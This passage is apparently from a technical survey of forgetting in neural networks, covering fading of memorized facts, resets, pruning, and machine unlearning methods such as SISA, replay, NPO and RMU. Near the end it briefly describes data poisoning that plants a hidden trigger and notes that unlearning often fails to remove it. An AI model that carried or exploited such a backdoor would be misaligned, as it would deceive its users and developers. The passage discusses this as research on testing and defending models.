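If the lines are extended to R = 0, the gain would be gone after about 100 billion further tokens for repeated passages and 230 billion for reworded ones. Chang and colleagues infer a *learnability threshold*. If a fact comes up again before the previous gain has faded, the gains add up until the model can state it. At longer intervals, the model never learns the fact, however long training lasts. Cutting the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128 shortened the projected time until the gain is gone by a factor of dozens.

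The projection goes far beyond the data, which cover only about 1,500 steps after the last insertion, or some 6 billion tokens. It also concerns only the model's outputs. Zhou found that relearning partly faded facts took about 18% fewer updates than learning facts the model had never seen.

The usual measure of a language model's progress is *perplexity*, the exponential of its average loss, and it can hide this fading completely. In *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 on one general collection of text and then on a second, similar one. Perplexity on the first collection kept improving during training on the second, because the model was getting better at common words and ordinary grammar, which make up most of any text.

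Liao and colleagues then tested only passages containing names that were more frequent in the first collection than in the second. They gave the model the 32 tokens before a name and checked whether the name appeared in its continuation. The model's success rate dropped sharply when training on the second collection began and recovered only slowly. In another experiment, they repeatedly trained the model on selected passages and then went back to ordinary pretraining data from the same source. Recall of the passages fell again, so a shift to different data was not the cause.

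The absolute scores in these experiments were very low. GPT-2 produced the right name in about 0.5% of cases in a standard run on the two collections mixed together, and in only 1.4% immediately after training on the test passages themselves. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its rate.

### Inserted text at a larger scale

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) uses random assignment to separate memorized text from text that is simply easy to predict. Hubble is a set of paired open language models. The standard model in each pair trains on a large English corpus, and its partner trains on the same corpus with added book passages, biographies, chats and test questions. The researchers randomly chose how many times to insert each text, from zero to 256. The insertions make up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and did not harm the models'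 general abilities.

The main set has eight models, with one or eight billion parameters and 100 or 500 billion tokens of training data. When a text appeared the same number of times in both corpora, models trained on the larger one memorized it less strongly, an effect Wei and colleagues call dilution. Six more models, each with one billion parameters, received the added text at different phases of training. These models could forget text that stopped appearing, and text added early posed less risk by the end of training. Wei and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a larger corpus and to place sensitive data early in training.

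Both measures reduce risk for only some of the data. Some examples must come last in training, and Jagielski and colleagues suggest that developers concentrate their privacy protections on them.

### What privacy amplification by iteration proves

*Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018) proves that earlier records get more protection in one kind of training. The procedure goes through n records once, in any order. For each record, it takes a gradient step with random Gaussian noise added to the gradient, then moves the weights back into an allowed region if they have left it. Nobody sees any weights except the final ones.

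The question is how much the final weights could depend on the record in position t. Feldman and colleagues compare the distribution of final weights with the distribution that would have resulted from a different record in that position. They measure the difference by *Rényi divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical and has an adjustable parameter α. It is at most

2αL² / (σ²(n + 1 − t))

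where L is the largest gradient any record can produce and σ is the size of the noise. In a run of 1,000 records, the bound for the first record is a thousandth of the bound for the last. Unlike a failed attack, this limits what anyone could learn about the record from the weights, by any method.

Replacing one record moves the weights by at most 2ηL, and under the assumptions below, later steps can't widen that gap. If m noisy steps remain, counting the one that used the record, the proof divides the gap into m equal pieces and uses the noise from each step to hide one of them. The privacy loss from a piece grows with the square of its size, so each piece adds 1/m² of the loss that hiding the whole gap in one step would cause, and the m pieces together add 1/m.

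This requires a convex loss, which has no separate valleys for training to settle in. It also requires gradients that are limited in size and change smoothly, and a suitably small step size. Neural network training meets few of these conditions. Its loss is not convex, and it ordinarily adds no Gaussian noise. *From Noisy Fixed-Point Iterations to Private ADMM for Centralized and Federated Learning* (2023) restates the result and makes explicit that the intermediate weights must also stay secret. OLMo's developers publish theirs, so outsiders can examine versions of the model saved much sooner after it trained on a given record.

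Jagielski and colleagues used a small example to show that, without convexity, the effect of a single training point can persist as more data arrives. An algorithm sorts points on a line into two groups. It starts with ten points near −1, ten near 1 and, in half the cases, a single point just below 0. That point joins the left group and moves its centre from −1 to about −0.91. Then 300 new points arrive, a hundred of them around 0.03. These hundred join the left group if the single point was present, because the left centre is then closer to them, and the right group otherwise. The new data therefore reinforces the difference the single point made, and a tester who saw only the final groups could tell with 97% accuracy whether it had been there.

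### One person's record

Training examples can fade on average while some people have no protection at all. Suppose an attack predicts whether each of 10,000 records was in the training set, half of them were, and it is right 50.5% of the time. That is close to chance, but the attack could still classify 100 records with certainty and guess on the other 9,900, since 100 correct answers plus 4,950 lucky guesses is 5,050 out of 10,000.

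The exposed records are likely to be unusual or to have many copies. In the averaging example, the proven bound grows with the square of how extreme a number is, so a number ten times as extreme needs a hundred times as many later steps to get the same bound. An obituary with an odd name and a rare profession, copied by thirty websites, could stay detectable long after a typical page had faded. Brennick's family could not know how many copies the developer collected or when the model last trained on one.

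A failed attack doesn't prove that a model has forgotten an example, since a better attack may succeed. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements can't prove forgetting, and they advise against using them in place of formal guarantees. Waiting for a record to fade is also a slow way to honour a deletion request. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2021) found continued training too slow to replace unlearning, although Jagielski and colleagues note that this result comes from small datasets.

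## Deliberate resets

In a *deliberate reset*, developers discard part of a network's learned state, rather than waiting for traces of earlier training to fade, so that the network learns better afterwards. Usually they replace some of the weights with fresh random values, like those a network has before training. They do this to escape a bad configuration of the weights, from which further training makes poor progress. Because they aren't trying to remove particular information, they rarely check what information survives.

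### Networks that stop learning

*Loss of plasticity* is a decline in a network's ability to learn new material, whereas catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old material. Under the practical criterion in *AltNet* (2025), a network has lost plasticity if training improves it less effectively than it would improve a freshly initialized network.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, paired up 1,000 classes of ImageNet photographs to make a long series of two-way tasks, such as telling cats from houses. They trained each network on one pair after another, testing it after each pair on new photographs of the same two classes. The tasks don't get harder, so falling scores mean the network is learning less well. Networks got up to 88% right on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did at best slightly better than a linear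 network, which has no hidden layers.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained an 18-layer network on five classes of images and added five more at a time until there were 100. They kept training it on the old classes, so it was not simply forgetting them. Its final accuracy was still 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on all 100 classes, and many of its units had become almost permanently inactive.

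Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, is ordinary training except that each step reinitializes a tiny share of the less-used units. This eliminated the 5% deficit. Dohare and colleagues conclude that sustained learning requires a random component. However, L2 regularization, which pulls all weights towards zero and involves no randomness, also kept the network learning through at least 5,000 of the two-way tasks. Used on its own, L2 regularization did less well with a simulated walking robot, where it made the weights so small that the robot could not settle on a good way of moving.

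### Primacy bias in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent collects its own training data by acting. Many agents store their experiences in a *replay buffer* and train on each one many times. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) found that such agents can overfit their first experiences, damaging the rest of their learning. The paper calls this *primacy bias*.

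They demonstrated it with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, on a simulated four-legged runner. One agent collected 100 data points, trained on them for 100,000 updates, and then continued normally, but it never recovered, even after almost a million new experiences. A second agent made nine updates per step and also performed badly, but a fresh agent that started with the second agent's replay buffer learned quickly. The stored data was good enough, so the problem was in the second agent's weights.

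Nikishin and colleagues therefore reinitialize the last layers of the agent's networks at regular intervals and keep the buffer. For SAC, whose networks are small, they reset every layer every 200,000 steps. The benefit depends on how many updates the agent makes per step, because more updates mean heavier reliance on early data. These are SAC's scores across ten control tasks, averaged over the middle half of the results:

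| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At one update per step, resets may even reduce performance, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Resetting only the final layer of a different agent raised the same kind of average from 0.38 to 0.48 on 26 Atari games, where a score of 0 is random play and 1 is human level. The ordinary mean rose more, from 0.58 to 0.91, but about half of that rise came from one game, Up N Down.

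Resetting layers to their exact initial values worked almost as well as resetting them to new random values, so unlucky starting weights were not the cause. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) suggests that primacy bias could result from loss of plasticity.

In more recent work, *AltNet* reports that full resets cause sharp drops in performance. Keeping several networks and resetting one at a time makes the drops smaller, but they remain significant because the newly reset network can still choose actions. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the advantage of periodic resets grows with noise in the agent's observations, but not with noise in its actions. On walker-run, the easiest of the three tasks tested, resets didn't improve final performance.

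### Shrink and perturb

A company that receives new data every day could save time by continuing to train yesterday's model, a practice known as *warm-starting*. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that warm-starting made image classifiers less accurate. They trained an 18-layer network on half of a set of CIFAR-10 photographs and then on the whole set. With the Adam optimizer, it classified 74.4% of unseen photographs correctly, compared with 78.0% for a network trained on the whole set from scratch.

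Some step sizes and batch sizes closed this gap, but then the warm-started networks took about as long to train as fresh ones. Their final weights also correlated little with their starting weights, which suggests that they had to forget the first round of training to do well.

Ash and Adams propose *shrink and perturb*, which changes every weight before the next round of training:

θ_new = λθ_old + p

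Here λ is between 0 and 1, and p is a small amount of random noise. When new photographs arrived 1,000 at a time, a network with λ = 0.6 matched the accuracy of networks retrained from scratch at every round, and trained much faster.

Shrinking can lower a network's confidence without changing its answers. Suppose a network has three layers with no bias terms, and its hidden units pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Multiplying all its weights by 0.6 multiplies its output scores by 0.6³, or 0.216. If the scores for two classes were 5 and 2, they fall to 1.08 and 0.43, and the probability of the first class falls from 95% to 66%. If the first class is correct, the loss on this example rises from 0.05 to 0.42, and the example again produces a sizeable gradient. Without shrinking, new examples produce much larger gradients than old ones in a warm-started network.

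Shrinking alone removes no information, since anyone who knows λ can divide by it to get the old weights back. The noise destroys some, but perhaps not much. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) multiplies the old weights by 0.4 and adds new random initial weights multiplied by 0.1. Suppose an old weight is 0.5 and the new random weights are typically about 0.05 in size. The result is 0.2, give or take 0.005. Dividing by 0.4 recovers the old weight with a typical error of 0.0125.

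### Forget-and-relearn cycles

Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, describe many training methods as cycles of forgetting and relearning. They define a forgetting operation f on a trained network N by two conditions. It must lower the network's accuracy on its training data D whenever that accuracy is above chance, and it must satisfy

I(f(N); D) > 0

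so the network has to keep some information about the data. Deeb and Roger's condition for removal requires zero instead, but only for one particular answer. One operation could satisfy both definitions by keeping general features and erasing a single fact, but forget-and-relearn methods don't aim for that.

Zhou and colleagues reinitialize the later layers of an image classifier, retrain the whole network on the same data, and repeat. On a small set of flower photographs, an 18-layer network scored 51.0% after one round of training. Ten more rounds raised this to 66.9% without resets and to 70.9% with a reset before each round. The method also helped on several other small datasets, but not significantly on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

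The improvement came mainly from the layers that were not reset. When Zhou and colleagues froze the early layers after the first round, resetting and retraining the later ones did not significantly improve the results. When they instead randomized most of the later layers each round and kept them frozen, training the early layers still improved the results substantially. They infer that repeated retraining strengthens features that remain useful whatever values the later layers have.

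Their experiments also show that random damage to the weights is selective. They randomly relabelled a tenth of a set of handwritten digits and trained a small network until it classified every training example as labelled. Reinitializing some of its weights then reduced its accuracy more on the mislabelled digits than on the others. This helps explain why resets can reduce overfitting, but it also means well-supported information is likely to survive them.

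A reset can even leave the outputs on the training data almost unchanged. An older method, *knowledge evolution*, reinitializes the same subset of weights before every round of training. After the first two rounds, the network's training accuracy stayed near 100% right after each reset, presumably because the network no longer depended on those weights. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a network returns to the same solution if it forgets too little and can't accumulate progress if it forgets too much. Sanati and colleagues likewise report that an intermediate amount of forgetting can make learning most efficient in the settings they studied.

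### Resetting a language model's embeddings

A language model's first layer holds an *embedding*, a list of adjustable numbers, for each token in its vocabulary. One way to adapt an English model to another language is to learn new embeddings for that language while keeping the rest of the network, the *body*, fixed. This works poorly when there is little text in the new language. In *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023) prepared a model for new embeddings by repeatedly resetting its existing ones during pretraining.

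They trained a 12-layer model on English text for 125,000 updates. Every 1,000 updates, they replaced all the embeddings with random values and cleared the optimizer's records for them, but did not reset the body. The loss jumped after each reset and then fell again as the model relearned its English embeddings.

They then adapted the model to other languages with only five million tokens each, and tested whether it could tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Average accuracy was 62.7%, compared with 53.3% for a model pretrained without resets. With resets, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 59.5% in Arabic, but fell from 65.8% to 62.8% in Vietnamese and by one percentage point in English.

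Chen and colleagues suspect that the resets force the body to store more general knowledge that doesn't depend on particular embeddings, but they didn't test this directly. If they are right, the resets would make the body's knowledge more robust to losing the embeddings, which is close to the opposite of removing that knowledge.

### What a reset leaves behind

All five methods leave either part of the old network or data from which the network can relearn, and most leave both.

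| Method | What it overwrites | What stays in the network | What it retrains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resets against primacy bias | The last layers, or every layer | Any earlier layers | The replay buffer and new experiences |
| Shrink and perturb | Every weight, in part | A smaller, noisy copy of every weight | Old and new data together |
| Later-layer resets | The later layers | The early layers | The same training data |
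| Embedding resets | All embeddings | The body | More of the same corpus |
| Continual backpropagation | A few little-used units at each step | The other units | Whatever data comes next |

The optimizer can also carry information past a reset. Adam's running averages of recent gradients depend on the training data, and with default settings one fades in about 10 updates and the other in about 1,000. Nikishin and colleagues cleared the averages along with the weights, but found that keeping them made almost no difference to performance. That finding concerns how well the agent learns, so a developer who promised to remove information would still have to clear the averages.

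The replay buffer is the hardest case to classify. Immediately after a reset of all SAC's networks, the weights hold nothing from the agent's experience, so they meet Deeb and Roger's condition. But in tasks where primacy bias was not a problem, the agent returned to its previous level within a few thousand steps by retraining on the experiences in the buffer. Nikishin and colleagues also tried emptying the buffer at each reset, using an agent that learns from images. That agent had to learn almost from scratch even though it kept its earlier layers, so the buffer evidently held most of what it needed to recover.

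The network forgot, but the network and its buffer together did not, so whether the agent forgot anything depends on whether the buffer counts as part of it. Deleting one experience from the buffer before a reset may not remove all of that experience's influence. It had helped shape the old weights, which the agent used to choose later actions, and the experiences those actions produced may still reflect it.

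Information can also survive a reset without a buffer. Nikishin and colleagues contrast their method with that of Igl and colleagues (2021), who train a completely new network to imitate the old one, a technique called *distillation*. The new network can learn whatever the old network's outputs reveal. Unlearning researchers have also used distillation, after adding noise to an unlearned model's weights.

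### The return of pruned concepts

Setting weights to zero, or *pruning* them, is a more targeted way to discard part of a network. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tested whether pruning could remove a concept. They fine-tuned small language models to label the names of people, places and organizations in news text. They then ranked each model's neurons by how much their responses to place names differed from their responses to other words, and pruned the top half.

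In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, the F1 score, which combines missed names and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after pruning. Two epochs of retraining brought it back to 0.915. Before pruning, the last layer had the highest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names, but after retraining, a middle layer did. One neuron that had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" now also responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese". Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were primed to take over the concept because they had represented something similar, but they caution that the relationship is unclear.

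The retraining used the same dataset as the original fine-tuning, and its English training portion alone has 7,140 labelled place names. The model could therefore have relearned the concept from those labels, and the experiment did not include a retraining run without them. The recovery was also not especially fast, since the original fine-tuning had taken only three epochs. A better test would be to retrain the pruned model only on people and organizations, then check whether it could also label places.

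It is also doubtful that pruning had removed the concept. In DistilGPT2, another small model, pruning the neurons most associated with place names lowered the overall F1 score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning the same number at random lowered it to 0.219. The neurons left after the targeted pruning were evidently enough for most of the task. Lo and colleagues' results are good evidence that a pruned network can quickly regain an ability when it trains on the right data, but they don't show how much of the concept had survived pruning.

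### When a reset removes information

A reset removes a piece of information only if it overwrites everything that carries that information and the network does not relearn it. The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. In *iterative magnitude pruning*, a developer trains a network, permanently sets its smallest weights to zero, and returns the others to their initial values, so only the zeros remain from training. Yet Zhou and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which such networks performed better than chance before any retraining. The choice of which weights to remove had depended on the training data, so the pattern of zeros carried information about that data.

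Resetting the last few layers might not erase Oda Brennick's birth year, because it could be stored in the layers that are kept. Hase and colleagues' experiments give little reason to trust a method for locating it. Even if the reset did erase the year, retraining on a corpus that still included her obituary could put it back.

A developer can meet both conditions by resetting every weight, clearing the optimizer state, and retraining on data that neither states nor implies the year, which produces a never-exposed model.

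## Machine unlearning

*Machine unlearning* is the deliberate removal of chosen data or knowledge from a trained model, usually without retraining it from scratch. Interest in it grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lets people demand that companies erase their personal data. Machine learning researchers often take this right to also cover models trained on the data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that this reading is still open to debate. They add that deleting a whole model over one request would be extreme, since the model also learned from thousands of other people's data. Developers now also propose unlearning as a way to address copyright disputes and remove dangerous knowledge.

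### Records, facts and capabilities

"Unlearning" can refer to three goals. One is to remove the influence of particular training records, such as Oda Brennick's obituary. The forget set is then a list of those records, and the unlearned model should behave like a never-exposed model, one trained on everything else.

A developer may instead want the model to lose the answers to particular questions, such as Brennick's birth year, wherever it learned them. Deeb and Roger's condition, zero mutual information between the weights and the answer, describes this goal without reference to any document.

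The target can also be a capability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried to make a small model lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. In such work, the forget set contains examples that demonstrate the unwanted capability, and the examples need not come from the model's training data. The ideal result is a model trained on data with everything directly related to the capability filtered out.

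Facts and capabilities don't have clear boundaries. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that unlearns bomb-making should lose only the instructions or also the relevant chemistry. This question doesn't arise when the target is a fixed list of records.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

The formal definitions concern records. Let D be the training data, F the forget set, and R the retain set, which is D without F. Training on R produces a never-exposed model Θ_R. Training on D and then unlearning F produces an unlearned model Θ′. Unlearning is *exact* if, for every choice of D and F,

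distribution of Θ′ = distribution of Θ_R

The definition compares distributions because training is random. The starting weights and the order of the data vary from run to run, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. Because no single set of weights is correct, exactness is a property of the whole procedure.

*Approximate unlearning* allows a small difference between the two distributions. The most common version borrows its form from differential privacy. It requires that, for every set A of possible models,

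Pr[Θ′ ∈ A] ≤ e^ε Pr[Θ_R ∈ A] + δ

Pr[Θ_R ∈ A] ≤ e^ε Pr[Θ′ ∈ A] + δ

Pr is a probability over the randomness of training and unlearning, and e is about 2.718. A can be any property of a model, such as "answers 1931 when asked for Brennick's birth year". ε limits how far the ratio of the two probabilities can be from 1, and δ allows a small additional difference between them. If both are zero, unlearning is exact.

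Suppose that 10% of never-exposed models guess 1931, and that ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.001. The share of unlearned models that answer 1931 must then be at most 11.2% by the first inequality and at least 9.0% by the second. The lower limit rules out models that always avoid 1931, because that would reveal the year.

Differential privacy limits how much any record can affect a model during training. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, argue that this is no substitute for deletion, because each record can still have a small influence. Reducing that influence to zero would stop the model from learning anything. They also reject approximate unlearning for their purposes, because its guarantee is only probabilistic.

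Yoon and colleagues accept other measures of distance, including distances between models' outputs. Similar outputs are a weaker guarantee, since two models can produce them while storing different information in their weights. Proofs of approximate unlearning also rely on mathematical assumptions. According to Bogen and colleagues, nearly all methods with such proofs were developed for non-generative models.

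### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues make exact unlearning cheaper by limiting in advance which weights a record can affect. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), has five steps:

1. Divide the training data at random into k *shards*, with each record in only one.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, and share nothing between the models.
3. Divide each shard into s *slices*. Train its model on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, saving the weights before each new slice.
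4. To make a prediction, let the k models vote.
5. To delete a record, remove it from its shard, return to the weights saved before its slice arrived, and repeat the training from there.

Suppose a company has a million records and splits them evenly into 20 shards. Without SISA, deleting one record means retraining on the other 999,999. With sharding alone, the company retrains one model on 49,999 records, which takes about one-twentieth of the computation.

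Slicing further reduces retraining time, by an amount that depends on where the record is. With 50 slices per shard, deleting a record in the last slice requires repeating only the final stage of training, which makes deletion up to (s + 1)k/2 = 510 times faster than full retraining. Slicing saves no time for a record in the first slice. On average across all positions, it saves about a third of the shard's retraining time, so deletion is about 30 times faster than full retraining overall. These figures assume that training time is proportional to the number of records processed.

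The advantage shrinks when several people ask at once. Eight random records fall into about seven of the 20 shards on average, and the company must retrain all of those models. With 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues report these results:

| Data | Records deleted | Speed compared with full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times as fast | Under 2 percentage points |
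| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times as fast | Under 2 percentage points |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 39 | 1.36 times as fast | 19.45 percentage points (top-5 accuracy) |

The ImageNet models lose accuracy because each trains on too few examples per class. Starting from pretrained models cut the drop in accuracy to about two points, but SISA's guarantee then doesn't cover the pretraining data.

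The guarantee also assumes that deletion requests don't depend on the published models, but real requests might, for example if people ask for deletion after seeing a model reproduce their data. Such requests contain information about the random choices made during training. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) extends the guarantee to these requests by choosing the shards independently of one another, so that one record can fall into several.

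SISA suits large language models poorly. If a developer split the training text among 20 models, each would learn from only a twentieth of it, and every answer would require running all 20. Developers also cannot add SISA to a model that was trained in the ordinary way.

### Deterministic replay

Another way to delete records exactly is to rerun the original training without them. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) does this for a single language model by making training fully repeatable.

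During training, the system logs which records went into each small batch, in what order, and with what random seed and step size. It also saves *checkpoints*, copies of the weights and the optimizer's state. When someone requests a deletion, the system finds the first training step that used the record and loads the latest checkpoint from before that step. It then repeats the rest of training from the log, replacing the deleted record with dummy text that has zero weight in the loss. The loss is a sum over examples rather than an average, so replacing one example doesn't change the others' contributions to it.

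Abdullah X compared each replay with a separate run that blanked the same places but read from the original data store. For Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, all 2,775,208,960 parameters and the optimizer's state matched bit for bit after a random 5% of the data was deleted. Replay was also exact for a smaller Pythia model and for Llama 3.2 1B. The two runs shared most of their code, so the comparison could miss an error common to both.

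Exact replay can take almost as long as the original training run. If m deleted records are scattered at random through one pass over the data, the system must repeat about m/(m + 1) of training on average. The m records divide the run into m + 1 stretches of equal average length, and the system can skip only the first. Deleting one record therefore means repeating half the run on average, and deleting 20 means repeating 95%. For Pythia 2.8B, replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

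These runs continued the training of published models, so the method can't remove anything those models had already learned. It also ran on one graphics processor at a time, and the exact match depends on keeping the same hardware and software.

The result is exact only relative to a version of the original run with blanks in place of the deleted records. Ordinary retraining would pack the remaining records together, which produced different weights in the smaller Pythia model. A deleted record's former position therefore still affects the replayed training, although its contents do not. The log also keeps the record's identifier, which may need protection.

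In the Llama experiment, deleting 400 of 4,000 question-and-answer examples barely changed the model's scores on those questions. Training had used a very small step size, and Abdullah X did not measure the model's knowledge beforehand, so there may have been little to forget.

### Unlearning by fine-tuning

SISA and replay require preparation before training. To unlearn something from a finished language model, developers usually fine-tune it with a loss that has one term for the forget set and another for the retain set.

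*Gradient difference* uses

L = −L_forget + αL_retain

where L_forget and L_retain are the ordinary prediction losses on the two sets, and α sets the importance of the retain set. Because of the minus sign, fine-tuning makes the forget text less probable. With α = 0, the method is *gradient ascent*, which tries to run training on the forget set backwards.

The weakness of this loss is that L_forget has no upper limit. Cutting the probability of "1931" from 5% to 0.5% raises L_forget by 2.3, and so does every further tenfold cut, so there is always more to gain by continuing. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that gradient ascent alone soon destroys a model's general abilities and leaves it producing gibberish. They call this *catastrophic collapse*.

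Their alternative, *negative preference optimization* (NPO), replaces the forget term with

L_NPO = (2/β) · average of log(1 + (π_θ / π_ref)^β)

The average is over the forget set. For each prompt, π_θ is the probability that the current model gives to the answer in the forget set, π_ref is the probability that the base model gave it, and β is a positive setting. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, except that each example has a weight:

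W = 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β)

At the start the two probabilities are equal and W is 1. With β = 1, W falls to 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as it was in the base model, and to 0.02 once it is a hundredth as likely. NPO therefore gives less weight to answers it has already made improbable. As β approaches zero, W stays close to 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting weights grows only logarithmically with the number of steps under NPO, but linearly under gradient ascent.

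Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. They compared how strongly the unlearned model and a never-exposed model favoured right answers over wrong ones. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO with a retain term produced a model that kept most of its general abilities and that a statistical test could not distinguish from the never-exposed model. The retain term also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it preserves the usual form of an answer, so the unlearned model gives fluent wrong answers, as a never-exposed model would.

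NPO's loss, however, uses only the base model as a reference. If the base model gives 1931 a probability of 90% and a never-exposed model would give it 10%, nothing in the loss makes NPO stop at 10%.

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) changes a model's internal activations instead of targeting its answers directly. Its loss has the form

L = average of ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · average of ‖h(x_r) − h_base(x_r)‖²

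Here h(x) is the list of activations at a chosen layer when the model reads the text x, and h_base(x) is the same for the base model. The texts x_f and x_r come from the forget and retain sets, u is a random direction, and c sets how far to push the activations along it. The first term moves the activations on forget text towards a meaningless target, and the second keeps the activations on retain text close to those of the base model.

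Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, suggest that a random target adds a lot of noise to the activations, which makes it harder for the model to retrieve the knowledge. They prove that in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly close to perpendicular to the direction that represents a given concept, so it is unlikely to push the model towards that concept. The developer has to choose the random direction once and keep it, because choosing a new one at every step would leave the activations aligned with those of the base model.

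They also tested a variant that adds a vector to the base model's activations instead of replacing them. In Mistral-7B, a random vector lowered accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological and cybersecurity knowledge, from 55.7% to 25.5%, about the level of guessing. A vector associated with truthfulness lowered accuracy to 25.0% and also raised the model's score on a test of truthful answers from 28.2% to 34.1%, a score the random vector had left almost unchanged. The developer can thus choose what replaces the lost answers, but the training loss only specifies target activations and has no term that measures whether the weights still hold the knowledge.

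Researchers disagree about how to classify these methods. Ren and colleagues count gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, and RMU as suppression. Yoon and colleagues also group methods by their aims, but they say gradient ascent and NPO suppress outputs, while RMU obfuscates internal representations. In Deeb and Roger's relearning tests, further training brought back most of the lost accuracy, which is evidence against classifying gradient difference as removal.

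### When the document goes and the fact stays

Retraining without Oda Brennick's obituary leaves her birth year in the weights if other documents state it. Suppose ten others, including a university history and a botanical yearbook, give the year as 1931. Even if the obituary had misprinted it as 1913, the retrained model would come from the same distribution and would probably still output 1931.

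Mutual information makes the difference precise. With the retain set R held fixed, exact deletion guarantees that

I(Θ′; F | R) = 0

so the weights carry no further information about the forget set. Deeb and Roger's condition, I(Θ′; Y) = 0, concerns the year Y itself, which also appears in the other ten documents. If a coin toss had set the year in all eleven, an analyst could still work out the result from the retrained weights.

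A model that refused to give the year would not even count as having unlearned the obituary. If 90% of retrained models answer 1931 and unlearned models never do, the second inequality for approximate unlearning requires δ to be at least 0.9, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless. Yoon and colleagues accept this consequence and hold that a correctly unlearned model should be able to use information that remains in data the developer may lawfully keep.

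A model can also produce deleted information that no remaining document contains. Bogen and colleagues note that a model might generate a phone number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. It might also infer someone's health from public details in a prompt and from the records of similar people.

To remove the birth year by deleting data, the developer would have to find all eleven documents and every indirect clue, such as the sentence about Brennick's fortieth birthday. Bogen and colleagues describe the same difficulty with removing Spiderman. Deleting the copyrighted pictures would leave photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, but deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would remove far too much.

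### When the fact goes quiet and the document leaves a trace

Now suppose the developer leaves the training data alone and uses NPO to stop the model from answering questions about Brennick's birth year. The model no longer says 1931, but the developer has done nothing about the obituary's other effects on the weights.

A membership test could reveal this, because the model's loss on the obituary may still be unusually low. Gradient ascent on the whole obituary might not help, because an unusually high loss would be just as suspicious. But Deeb and Roger point out that a membership test wouldn't establish whether the model's weights contain a particular fact.

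The trace that training data leaves in a model can be a general skill. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on another company's worked solutions to mathematical problems. Fine-tuning could later make the model refuse those exact problems without removing the general improvement in mathematics it gained from the solutions. If a model trained without the solutions would lack that improvement, properly deleting them means removing the improvement too.

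Data poisoning provides a practical test of unlearning. An attacker plants training examples that cause some unwanted behaviour, such as a wrong response to a secret trigger. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025), who used the planted examples as the forget set and found that existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behaviour.

A filter on the model's outputs leaves even more information in the model, since it doesn't change the weights at all. As Bogen and colleagues observe, a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman probably has to learn what Spiderman looks like, so the complete system still contains the information.

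### The dispute over the word

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for the deletion of specified records, judged by comparison with a model never exposed to them. They would call other goals suppression, editing, obfuscation or alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend). Their main complaint is that papers test for a different guarantee from the one they imply. TOFU, for example, was designed for comparison with a never-exposed model, but several later papers left out that comparison and counted any failure to give the right answer as success. A model that refuses every question would do well on such a test, although a never-exposed model might give a reasonable or partly correct answer.

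Bogen and colleagues see the same confusion but keep a broad definition that includes both removal and suppression. They argue that neither can replace the other, and that suppression arguably has nothing to do with unlearning. They also avoid the term "exact unlearning", because readers might think that unlearning can perfectly remove anything, including general concepts.

Lee and colleagues use "unlearning" to mean removing capabilities, and they say their definition differs from the one in privacy research. They are concerned about an attacker who can fine-tune a model until a dangerous skill returns. Such an attacker doesn't care which documents taught the skill, and the developer may be unable to identify them all. Deeb and Roger also use the word to mean removing dangerous knowledge.

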